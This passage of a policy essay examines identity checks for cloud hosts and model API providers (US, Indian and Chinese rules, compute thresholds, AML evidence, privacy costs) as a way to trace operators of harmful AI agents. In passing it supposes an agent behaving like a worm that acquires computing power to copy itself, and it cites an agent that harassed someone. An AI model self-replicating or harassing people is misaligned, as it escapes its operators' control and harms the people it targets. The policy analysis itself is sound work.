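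The scheme is meant for developers of the most capable models, and Egan and Heim exclude the computing power needed to run finished models. In a footnote on agents, they say an AI model might behave like a computer worm and try to acquire more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, so they recommend checking that whoever rents the chips is a legitimate legal entity. A private operator who rents a server would pass that check.

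The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a small server with two processor cores performs 100 billion operations a second. Running at full speed for a year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, it would perform:

10^11 × 3.2 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations

The model does far more work than the server, but it does it on the provider's chips. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. If the model uses 100 billion parameters, and the agent is as active as the one in Bollinger and colleagues' estimate, a year's work comes to:

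5 × 10^6 tokens × 365 days × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations

The table compares these with an operator who rents eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to run an open-weight model. The comparison uses an assumed speed of about 10^15 operations a second per chip.

| What is running | Operations in a year | Time needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| A small server at full speed | 3 × 10^18 | About 30 million years |
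| A hosted model serving one very active agent | 4 × 10^20 | About 270,000 years |
| Eight rented H100 chips at full speed | 3 × 10^23 | About 400 years |

These figures are rough, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. A threshold low enough to cover the small server would also cover nearly every other customer of every cloud host, which would make the threshold pointless.

The newest American rule on remote computing has the same gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and it requires those data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Until then, export controls had largely not applied to such access. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014,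 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The new control applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a customer would need around 760 of them to reach the threshold. The eight chips in the table would total about 1 per cent of the threshold, and an ordinary small server has none of the chips the rule covers.

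### Rules in force in India and China

In April 2022, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions to data centres, cloud hosts, providers of virtual private servers (small rented servers) and VPN (virtual private network) companies, which route customers' traffic through other computers to hide their internet addresses. All these companies must record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, the rental dates, the customer's reason for renting, and the internet addresses they gave the customer. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

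The requirement to record internet addresses is especially useful for attribution because a host should still be able to match an address in a victim's log to a customer years later. The customer's stated reason for renting is less useful because an OpenClaw user and the operator of an agent that later harassed someone could both truthfully write "personal assistant".

The clearest effect so far has been on VPN companies. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced in June 2022 that they would remove their servers from India, because keeping these records would break their promise not to log what customers did. ExpressVPN and Surfshark still offered Indian internet addresses through machines in other countries. The directions therefore moved some machines out of reach of an Indian inspection while people in India kept using the services.

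It is much harder to tell whether the directions reduced abuse. CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million security incidents in 2022 and 2 million in 2024, but the directions also require organisations to report incidents within six hours, which could have raised the count even if attacks had become less common. There seems to be no published comparison of abuse from Indian servers before and after the change. The VPN companies are also a poor guide to how other hosts responded, because few hosts sell anonymity as their main product.

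China's requirements are broader. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to collect customers' real identities before providing internet access, domain names, telephone service or messaging. A 2022 law against telecommunications and online fraud extends this requirement to server hosting and cloud services. Companies must refuse service to anyone who does not provide their real identity.

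China's know-your-customer rules did not stop people there from running agents carelessly, and they weren't designed to. About half of the exposed OpenClaw panels that CyberDesserts found in March 2026 were on machines run by Chinese hosting companies. Some of those machines were outside China, where other rules may apply. For the machines in China, the host should know which customer to warn, but the panels were still open at the time of the scan.

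People also buy or borrow accounts that others have registered. To prevent this, the 2022 law forbids buying, selling, renting out or lending telephone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts. The registered holder may be a student who sold the account for a small sum and knows nothing about the agent. Investigators could still question that person, which they couldn't do if the name were invented.

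| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whose identity companies must check | Would it cover a $5 server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Apparently not finalised | Foreign customers of American hosts and their foreign resellers | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | A proposal by researchers | Customers above a computing threshold | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips, 2026 | In force | Data-centre customers and their owners, mainly to find links to embargoed countries | No |
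| CERT-In directions, 2022 | In force in India | Customers of data centres, VPNs, virtual servers and cloud hosts | Yes |
| China's real-name laws, 2017 and 2022 | In force | Customers of most internet services, including cloud hosts | Yes |

### Identity checks by model API providers

Model API providers have introduced identity checks that no law requires. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a "Verified Organization" status for API customers who wanted its most advanced models and some extra functions. Someone from the organisation must present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. A private person can hold an organisation account, so the requirement can apply to someone running a single agent.

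In February 2026, OpenAI added a separate scheme for security work. Its most capable coding model at the time could refuse or restrict requests that looked like hacking, and people doing this work legitimately could verify their identity to have this happen less often. Anthropic has a similar scheme and has also begun asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer Claude. The ban is similar to the beneficial-owner checks in the US cloud proposal, but it depends on customers telling the truth. Moonshot AI's fraudulent accounts show how a large business can get around such a ban.

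These checks mostly control access to the strongest models and the most dangerous abilities, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent serious hacking or biological misuse. They are less useful against everyday harm, since writing an insulting blog post or sending 500 unwanted messages doesn't require the best model. An operator who doesn't want to show a passport can usually choose a model that doesn't require one. If the operator goes through an aggregator, the model's developer may know only who the aggregator is, unless the developer requires the aggregator to check its customers.

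The 90-day limit could hinder repeat offenders, such as the person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts. If every account needed a document, and each document worked only once in three months, opening 29 accounts would take one person about seven years or require 28 other people's documents. This calculation applies OpenAI's rule to another company's customer, and the rule does not cover ordinary chatbot accounts, which that person may have used. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how many banned customers its checks have kept out.

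### How well identity checks have worked elsewhere

The best test of whether companies carry out such checks involved firms that set up other companies. International standards require these firms to identify their customers, because criminals use companies with hidden owners, known as shell companies, to move money. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they comply in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company and preferred to stay confidential.

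Of the replies received, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had pressed other countries to adopt them.

The study also randomly varied the content of the emails. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to ask for documents, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them much less likely to ask. When the supposed customer looked like a possible terrorist financier, fewer firms replied, but the share that demanded certified documents also fell. Firms treated customers who looked like corrupt officials about the same as everyone else.

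These results cast doubt on "risk-based" checks like those in the US cloud proposal, which depend on companies recognising risky customers and asking them for more information. However, the researchers stopped before buying a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The results also may not apply fully to cloud hosts, most of which sign up customers through a website. Software that requires a document from every customer won't skip the check by mistake or because an email seemed friendly, but it may accept a stolen or altered document that a careful person would question.

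Checks may achieve little even when companies carry them out. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that authorities around the world recover about $3 billion a year from criminals, or roughly 0.1 per cent of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds. The paper put companies' spending on complying with the rules against money laundering at about $300 billion a year, around 100 times the amount recovered.

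One reply is that recovered money is the wrong measure of success, because identity checks may deter some criminals, make laundering slower and more expensive for others, and help police solve crimes without recovering anything. A tax inspectorate would look equally wasteful if people counted only the money it seized from evaders and not the tax others paid because they expected an inspection. The size of criminal proceeds is also a guess, since criminals do not disclose their income.

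But these points do not show that the rules work either. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that governments lacked the information to judge. If banks still lack good evidence after more than 30 years of checks and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, cloud regulators should collect it from the start. The US proposal would have partly done this by requiring hosts to report each year how often they failed to verify a customer, but it would not have measured whether abuse fell. Regulators could measure that by introducing the checks at different hosts at different times, in random order, and comparing the abuse reports each host received.

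### What a verified name adds

A host that has checked every customer's passport can't tell from those checks whose agent is doing harm. It would need traffic records, a victim's report or a tip from a model provider to know which customers to investigate.

A customer's name becomes much more useful once somebody has traced the harm to an account. The host can then refuse that person a new server, police can ask other companies about them, and a court can hold them responsible. If the American hosts that rented servers to the Rustock botnet's controllers had checked identities reliably, Microsoft might have learned a controller's name, or at least found someone who had let the controllers use theirs.

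In the MJ Rathbun case, identity verification would have helped less than it might seem. The companies involved probably had enough account information already, and even if the host had a passport scan on file, Shambaugh would still have needed a court order or police help to get a name. A name is also of little use when it belongs to another victim, such as the owner of a stolen API key.

Identity checks could deter some people from letting an agent cause harm. An operator who has shown a passport knows that the agent's behaviour could be traced to them, and may supervise it more carefully. This is plausible for hobbyists, but there is little direct evidence for it, and checks wouldn't have much effect on someone who has forgotten that the agent exists.

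Identity checks mostly reduce the privacy of people who run harmless agents or none at all. Many customers have good reasons not to give their names to a host. A journalist may rent a server to receive documents from a source, and a dissident may use one to get around censorship. The US proposal would protect foreign customers' records from unnecessary access within the company, but its stated purpose includes making those records available to law enforcement. In a country where criticising the government is a crime, the same kind of record could lead police to the dissident.

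Identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat company Discord disclosed that attackers had got into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Some of those users had sent the documents only to prove their age. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the South Korean websites Nate and Cyworld. At the time, South Korea required people to verify their identities before commenting on large websites. Its Constitutional Court struck down that requirement in 2012, partly because there was little sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

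If a host's identity records are stolen, customers can't change their faces or dates of birth the way they can change a password. Hosts could reduce this risk by using a specialist company that confirms a customer's identity and passes on only the result. Fewer hosts would then hold copies of the records, though the specialist would become a more valuable target. China introduced a state-run version in July 2025, which lets people prove their identity to websites without handing over the underlying details. It limits what the websites learn but gives the government a central role in how people identify themselves online.

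Some people could not pass a check because they have no official proof of identity, which the World Bank has estimated is true of about 850 million people, or because their documents come from countries that a provider does not support. Automated checks also make mistakes when documents are worn, names have changed or cameras are poor. A rejection with no appeal completely excludes a student who wants to learn programming on a $5 server, while a professional criminal may try another company.

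Hosts could limit these costs by asking for identity documents only when there is a reason. A new customer might start with a verified payment card and strict limits on outgoing email and traffic. The host could ask for proof of identity if the customer wanted those limits lifted or disputed a credible abuse report. A careless operator could keep a harmless agent running without proving their identity. A malicious operator could abandon the server when asked for proof. The host would then not learn the operator's name, but the agent on that server would stop.
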